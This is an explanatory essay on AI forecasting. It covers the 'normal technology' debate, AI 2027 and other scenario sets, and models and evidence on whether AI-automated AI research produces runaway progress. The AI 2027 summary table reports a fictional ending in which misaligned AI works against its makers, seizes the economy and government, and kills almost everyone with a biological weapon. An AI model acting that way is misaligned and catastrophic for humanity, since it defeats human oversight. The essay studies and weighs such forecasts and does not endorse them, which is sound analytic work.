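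A different objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, disputes the claims that diffusion will be slow and that strict speed limits apply. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a social media feed needs perhaps a million lines of code around its learned model, much of it written by hand. AI now writes such code, and according to oliviahelens, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own. AI may also be able to acquire tacit knowledge. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura suggests paying people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings.

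Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many barriers lie outside the technology, so improving it cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. Lawyers on both sides of a case can use AI to produce more documents without making the outcome any fairer. The argument is convincing for institutions that have no competitors, such as courts, but less so for an ordinary business, because a new rival designed around AI would have nothing to reorganise.

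AI companies face even fewer barriers. They do not need a medical regulator's approval to use a new coding tool, their staff are keen to try it, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than endangering lives. Narayanan said in Seoul that AI researchers were having to adapt first. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

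The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats METR's finding as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up its own development. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research would still not lead to superintelligence, because the limits on building and deploying powerful AI are largely external. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

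METR's estimate does not refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology, because AI can advance quickly in laboratories while hospitals change slowly. Faster progress through the later stages would be stronger evidence against the thesis, with hospitals, schools and ministries reorganising around AI in two or three years instead of twenty.

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not of risks. They agree that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how resilient society is. A reader can therefore accept their account of slow economic change and still worry about AI-assisted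 cyberattacks in the near future.

### Common ground with AI 2027

AI 2027, published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then helped them write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Asterisk that November.

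In a joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it requires long experience of the real world. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

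| Shared expectation | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating parts of AI research speeds up the whole, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | In doubt, given METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| AI cannot work independently for long periods | Until strong AGI | Looks wrong in software |
| Industries hand over tasks gradually | Until strong AGI | Looks right so far |
| AI may beat experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | 2027 or 2028 | Not due; looks likely |
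| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Before 2029 | Right so far |
| People still do most jobs, and the world looks much as it did in 2025 | Early 2029 | Right so far |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Already wrong in mathematics |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Not due |
| AI may still be too unreliable for settings that demand high assurance | 2029 | Not due |

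The expectation about science failed more than two years early. Claude had a human partner in its work on the Riemann hypothesis, but an OpenAI model had already disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The expectation could still hold for sciences that, unlike mathematics, depend on physical experiments. But AI 2027, which is known for predicting fast progress, made the same mistake, which shows that a forecast can be too cautious even when both camps agree on it.

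Several of the other items are worded so that almost no outcome could prove them wrong. The signatories said only that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not book a flight reliably in 2029, so they would not be wrong even if AI booked every flight perfectly. This wording made it easier for the signatories to agree.

Benchmarks may provide a better test of which camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that superhuman scores on software tests will not show that AI can replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. AI 2027 accepts that scores exaggerate usefulness, but treats some tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, including RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks. If AI beats the experts on RE-Bench by 2028 and laboratories still need human researchers for most of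 their work several years later, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about benchmarks in AI research, the field where their critics gave the scores the most weight.

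## Scenarios of transformative change

AI 2027 is a scenario, a coherent account of one possible future that people use to think and plan. A scenario may or may not include a probability, while a forecast gives a probability for a statement that others can later score. "There is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2029" is a forecast. A story about which company does it, who steals the software and how governments react is a scenario. Forecasts are easier to check, but scenarios show how one event could lead to the next.

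### Scenario planning at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenarios famous as a business method. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran its work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, described how they developed. In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and unintentionally assumed that business would continue as usual. Studies of the year 2000 then suggested that the oil market would turn in favour of sellers. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that hiring better forecasters would not solve the problem. Forecasts are usually right because the world usually changes little, so people come to trust them and are unprepared when it changes a lot. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

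Scenario planners begin by choosing driving forces, the factors that matter most to a decision and are hardest to foresee. They often take two of these forces, give each two possible outcomes and combine the outcomes in a grid. Wack did this in 1970 for Shell's French company, which faced a government that favoured national oil firms and competition from natural gas.

| | France opens its oil market | France keeps its existing rules |
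|---|---|---|
| Plentiful gas | Shell can compete freely, but gas takes customers from oil | Shell has a small share of a market under pressure from gas |
| Scarce gas | Shell can compete freely and oil has no strong rival | Oil has no strong rival, but Shell's share stays small |

Planners then test a decision, such as building a refinery, against each of the four futures. They don't need to know which future will happen if the decision would be profitable in all of them, but if it would be profitable in only one, they are betting on that future.

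Wack was dissatisfied with his own grid because it led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Four scenarios for the whole company did no better. Shell's managers were used to taking risks on exploratory wells, but they had geology to guide those decisions, and the scenarios gave them nothing comparable. Wack solved this by separating what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet arrived. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later.

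His team looked for similar certainties in oil by studying what each exporting country wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. The team concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them. In September 1972 it presented Shell's top management with scenarios in which supply was disrupted in 1975, though the actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

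To persuade managers who expected expansion to continue, the team also wrote out what that would require. In what became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, explorers had to make huge finds everywhere at once, exporting countries had to deplete their oil to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient finds at 30% in each oil province. With just three provinces and independent outcomes, the chance of sufficient finds in all of them would be 2.7%.

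Wack's 1973 scenarios for Shell relied on a confident prediction that oil prices would rise rapidly, although Harvard Business Review (2013) comments that scenario planning at the company was never really about predicting the future. Wack did say that his real aim was to change how managers pictured the world. The scenarios left open only when prices would rise, how far, and how others would react. To allow for error, the team also asked how much Shell would regret its preparations if the crisis came five or fifteen years late.

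The results were mixed. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He was judging his own work, and success at one company is weak evidence that scenarios generally help.

### The storyline of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a single storyline that splits near the end, whereas Wack's team wrote several futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. For *AI 2027* he worked with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

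AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI in the story greatly speeds up its own development. Its rise past human researchers could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than described, according to the scenario.

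| Period | Main events |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents appear, impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds giant data centres and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. |
| 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China starts to merge its AI projects. AI takes some jobs and creates others. |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding. China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. |
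| Later in 2027 | AI takes over AI research and advances to superintelligence. Signs that it is working against its makers leak to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. |
| "Race" ending | OpenBrain carries on. AI systems with goals of their own come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. |
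| "Slowdown" ending | OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to share human goals. |

The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said they added the other ending because they wanted to know what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find a plausible way for international politics to allow it.

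### Changing dates

The title misled many readers about what the team expected. When the team published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach the level of top human experts, but its median dates were later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2030. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but it moved later before publication. The team added a note about this to the scenario in November 2025.

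| When they forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that outperforms human programmers | Lifland's median: 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: 2029; Lifland's: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028; Lifland's: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
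| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | The whole team: probably in 2027 |

The team's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The latest change was mainly a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They have not settled on an explanation for the error.

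METR also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect a longer wait often accept that AI research will speed up, but think slow data collection in other fields will hold AI back. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection is convincing against the wider forecast, but much less so against the forecast for AI research. Both forecasts call for caution, because METR says they are uncertain and a single estimate for one company moved the dates so far.

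### How the story compares with 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 contains many specific claims, so its team can compare them with what has happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) covers the first year, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extends the comparison to August 2026.

| Claim in the story | Due | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
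| AI agents can order a meal or fill in a budget, but struggle to become popular | Mid-2025 | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills | Mid-2025 | Behind; the best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Behind; OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | 2025 | Slightly ahead; OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
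| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Wrong; American companies were within about two months of each other |
| AI transforms coding inside AI companies | Early 2026 | Very close |
| China merges its AI projects under state control | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Roughly right |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Probably wrong, given what AI agents can now do |

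The team also estimates the overall pace of events relative to the story, which it put at about 65% in February 2026 and 70% to 90% by August. The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions for 2025 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave an average of 75%, while the team's preferred method, which counts each category equally, gave 58% to 66%.

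In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the overall speedup at Anthropic is already 1.7 times. If that is right, actual progress has overtaken the scenario on this measure, and they put the lead at five months.

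This is a good record for a detailed story, though some of the claims were easy to get right. The AI Futures Project notes that the scenario's account of how companies train models was already true when it appeared. The worst errors were about people and governments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the team's biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. Good results on technical trends are therefore only limited evidence for the later chapters, which depend heavily on political decisions. The theft, the surge to superintelligence and the committee's vote all take place in 2027, so none of these predictions has been tested yet.

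### Scenario sets from public bodies

Public bodies tend to publish several scenarios at once. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts, and released it as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. The experts considered five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. GO-Science removed combinations whose outcomes made little sense together, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

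GO-Science's updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has five new scenarios that combine six uncertainties in different ways: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Use and jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use; job losses in certain sectors | Safeguards contain most harms |
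| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Wide use; considerable job losses | Safeguards struggle with many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work; many new roles | International standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI does most tasks without people; widespread job losses | Fairly strong |
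| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fast growth; widespread job losses | AI that does not share human goals poses severe risks |

The pairs show that the same technology can have different effects. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in one the labour market adapts, and in the other British workers lose their jobs while most of the profits go abroad. AI 2027 gives such differences much less attention, because its AI soon becomes so capable that they matter little. Its world is closest to Take-Off, which is only one of GO-Science's five scenarios.

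The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and test them. A ministry could ask, for example, whether a retraining scheme would be worth its cost in Slow Burn and still be adequate in Transformation Economy. All five scenarios share some expectations, such as further gains in AI's abilities and persistent barriers to adoption. These are the nearest equivalent to Wack's predetermined elements.

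GO-Science gives no probabilities because it holds that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. This avoids false precision but gives departments no guidance on how much to spend preparing for Take-Off compared with Slow Burn. The scenarios are also nearly impossible to refute, because GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each. AI 2027 is easier to refute because it names a specific test score and month.

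*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios. According to the OECD, these range from stalled to accelerated progress and use its own indicators of AI capability. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves, whereas GO-Science's scenarios also differ in what people do with it. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a similar range with five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and examines the economic, security and geopolitical implications of each.

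### Why detail can mislead

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen: AI automates coding, it then automates AI research, a rival country steals the model, governments decide to race, and the AI turns out to have goals of its own. If each step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

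Although each step is likely, the whole story has only about a one in three chance of coming true. Adding detail lowers the odds further. Lifland recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals it chose for the AI in its story. Adding a step with a 15% chance to the five above would cut the overall chance to about 5%.

People tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though a break for any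 reason must be at least as likely as one that follows an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

An unlikely scenario can still have a likely outcome if other events could produce the same result. Lifland thinks that once everyone relies on AI systems with hostile goals, disaster will follow by some means, and that the biological weapon is only one example. Showing that such a weapon is improbable would therefore not refute him, though he may still be wrong.

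Choosing the most likely event at every step can also mislead. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing will, but over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 the chance of at least one such event is 60%, so a story without any would probably be wrong. The team tried to include enough surprises to avoid this, and Lifland now thinks it should perhaps have included more.

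The main argument for concrete stories is that they expose assumptions that a probability does not show. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% may be imagining entirely different events, and neither will find out until they describe them. At Shell, detail made a comfortable future less believable, because managers could see the three miracles it required. The AI 2027 team's attempts to write a more robust happy ending failed, which showed them how much their hopes depended on making AI safe within a few months. Because the forecasters had stated each step separately, Tadepalli could accept one and reject the next.

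This works only if people examine the steps. Lifland values scenarios partly because they feel more real and pressing than an abstract argument, but that vividness also makes the conjunction fallacy easy to commit. Rival scenarios can partly offset this, and the team planned to award prizes for the best alternatives to its own. People can also look for measures that make sense in more than one scenario. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish reports that Lifland and Kapoor disagreed in a May 2025 debate about almost everything to do with pace, but both wanted AI companies to be more open about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for sudden job losses.

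## Whether AI that does AI research would set off runaway progress

The later chapters of AI 2027 depend on what happens once AI takes over AI research. In the story, progress then surges, but it could also continue at the old pace or slow down. Good gave the original argument for a surge, and Chalmers showed that the argument depends on whether the gains from each round of improvement hold steady or shrink. Researchers have since expressed that condition as a single number, which they can try to measure.

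### The condition for a runaway loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI did all the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems and only the software improved. Software efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work developers get from each chip. With a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers at work. Each doubling also uses up the easiest ideas, so the next one takes more research.

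The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it, so it takes only 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. For any r,

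(time for one doubling) ÷ (time for the previous doubling) = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r))

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With r = 2, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to about 20 months. With r = 0.7, the next three take 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months, so progress slows.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32 times the starting efficiency | Time to 1,024 times |
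|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 years | 27 years |

For r above 1, this is the hyperbola described earlier, with b = 1 − 1/r. The amount of work a chip can do is limited, so r must eventually fall and the surge must end. The practical effect depends on how many doublings happen first. With r = 2, five doublings would multiply the AI workforce by 32 in under a year and a half.

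In this model, an intelligence explosion can happen even if new ideas keep getting harder to find, which people sometimes give as a reason it cannot. Ideas get harder to find whatever the value of r, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce. With r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, and progress still runs away. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last, and the growing workforce can't keep up.

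### Chips, training runs and stubborn tasks

AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed and researchers work ten times as fast, progress is only 3.5 times as fast. Each doubling of software then speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, instead of 2, so progress runs away only if r is above 1.8. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes almost 15 years instead of 20 months.

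The exponents are guesses, and the calculation probably underestimates the loop's ability to sustain itself. Software that trains models with less computing power also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that requirement fell exactly in proportion to gains in software efficiency, the original condition, r above 1, would return. The effect of the chip limit therefore depends partly on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. If they can't, researchers need full-sized experiments, which use a lot of computing power.

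Training also takes time. Suppose a new generation of AI needs nine months of research and a three-month training run. If the research becomes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from twelve months to 3.9, so generations arrive only about three times as fast. Companies can shorten their training runs or improve a model after its main run, but both have drawbacks.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets only ten times faster. This limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, and it applies only while there are some that AI can't do.

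Kwa uses figures from Anthropic to test how strict this bottleneck is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the bottleneck in AI research is less strict than that, unless most of the extra code is of little use.

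### How much of the research AI already does

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that AI that does AI research could set off runaway progress. Alan Chan wrote it with many co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark of Anthropic.

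They first cite how quickly AI is taking over AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

Anthropic's two figures are too few to show which curve progress will follow. A straight line through them reaches 51% in January 2027, while a logistic curve, the usual shape for a share that cannot exceed 100%, reaches 92%. The last tasks may also be the hardest. The present share has only a modest effect by itself. If 26% of the work became instant and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger because AI also helps people with the remaining work.

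Chan and his co-authors point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but developers can copy AI systems that do research and run them in parallel. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they estimate one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level. In one of their scenarios, a year's advances take weeks.

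By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work about 100 times as fast to make a year's software progress in four weeks without more chips. Having a thousand times as many researchers might not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person. The writer Ramez Naam also argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

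Olson reports that Chan and his co-authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. They accept that limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent many of their scenarios. But they think the preliminary evidence shows that the feedback loop could overcome these obstacles. Clark went further in *Automating AI Research* (2026), giving a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That forecast is about full automation, which is necessary for the pure software loop but does not guarantee that r is above 1.

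### Signs that progress is speeding up

If the loop were already having a strong effect, progress should be speeding up. METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time fell to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months). Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

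A runaway loop would make doubling times keep shrinking, but other factors could too. Companies spent more on chips and on training for software tasks in those years, and METR has added much longer tasks to its tests. The measure can also exaggerate an acceleration. A model that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the time horizon could rise sharply even if the underlying abilities improved steadily.

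Data from OpenAI suggest the same. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown. The faster fall is good evidence that OpenAI found better methods, but it cannot show whether people or AI found them.

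The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company by a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results.

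| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken METR's conclusion. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which would not affect the conclusion in this way.

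Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case for an acceleration. He writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but that the internal models rule out that reading.

The 80% share that METR attributes to AI is a guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking this. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model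 training by itself, although Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

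Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater computing power and organisational investment.

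In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been using the term for any help from AI. The companies may also differ, in which case the result for Anthropic doesn't describe the whole industry. The October finding is better evidence because it came with measurements.

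### From faster researchers to faster progress

The overall pace of progress can change much less than the productivity of researchers. To estimate how much AI helps researchers, Kwa starts from the code researchers write, while Cotra starts from the overall pace of progress.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that. If output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Greenblatt's formula then implies that AI research would be about 1.8 times as fast.

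Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code written with AI can be longer without doing more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for each problem when they could use AI. Correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's preferred figure is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

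Cotra starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If better software and greater computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, software must now contribute three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in software progress. She assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in finding software improvements, so labour must speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that researchers must now be about ten times as productive.

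Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about twelve times, but their reports are weak confirmation. In the same METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions allowed only coarse answers. Today's AI is much better, and Anthropic's staff have more experience with it, but their estimates could still be far off.

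Cotra's method would overstate the gain from AI if something else had contributed more to the faster pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that computing power for experiments could be that other factor. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are four times as productive make progress 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power, but four times as fast with four times as much. Allowing for an increase in computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

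METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, but this conclusion does not cover computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. If he is right, AI still started the process by making more experiments worthwhile, but the loop is less self-sufficient than it looks because it also depends on more chips. These require factories, electricity and money, whereas AI can write better software within hours.

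According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a single doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain from a better tool. The acceleration compounds only if the improved models speed up research by more than the difficulty of finding the next round of ideas slows it down.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

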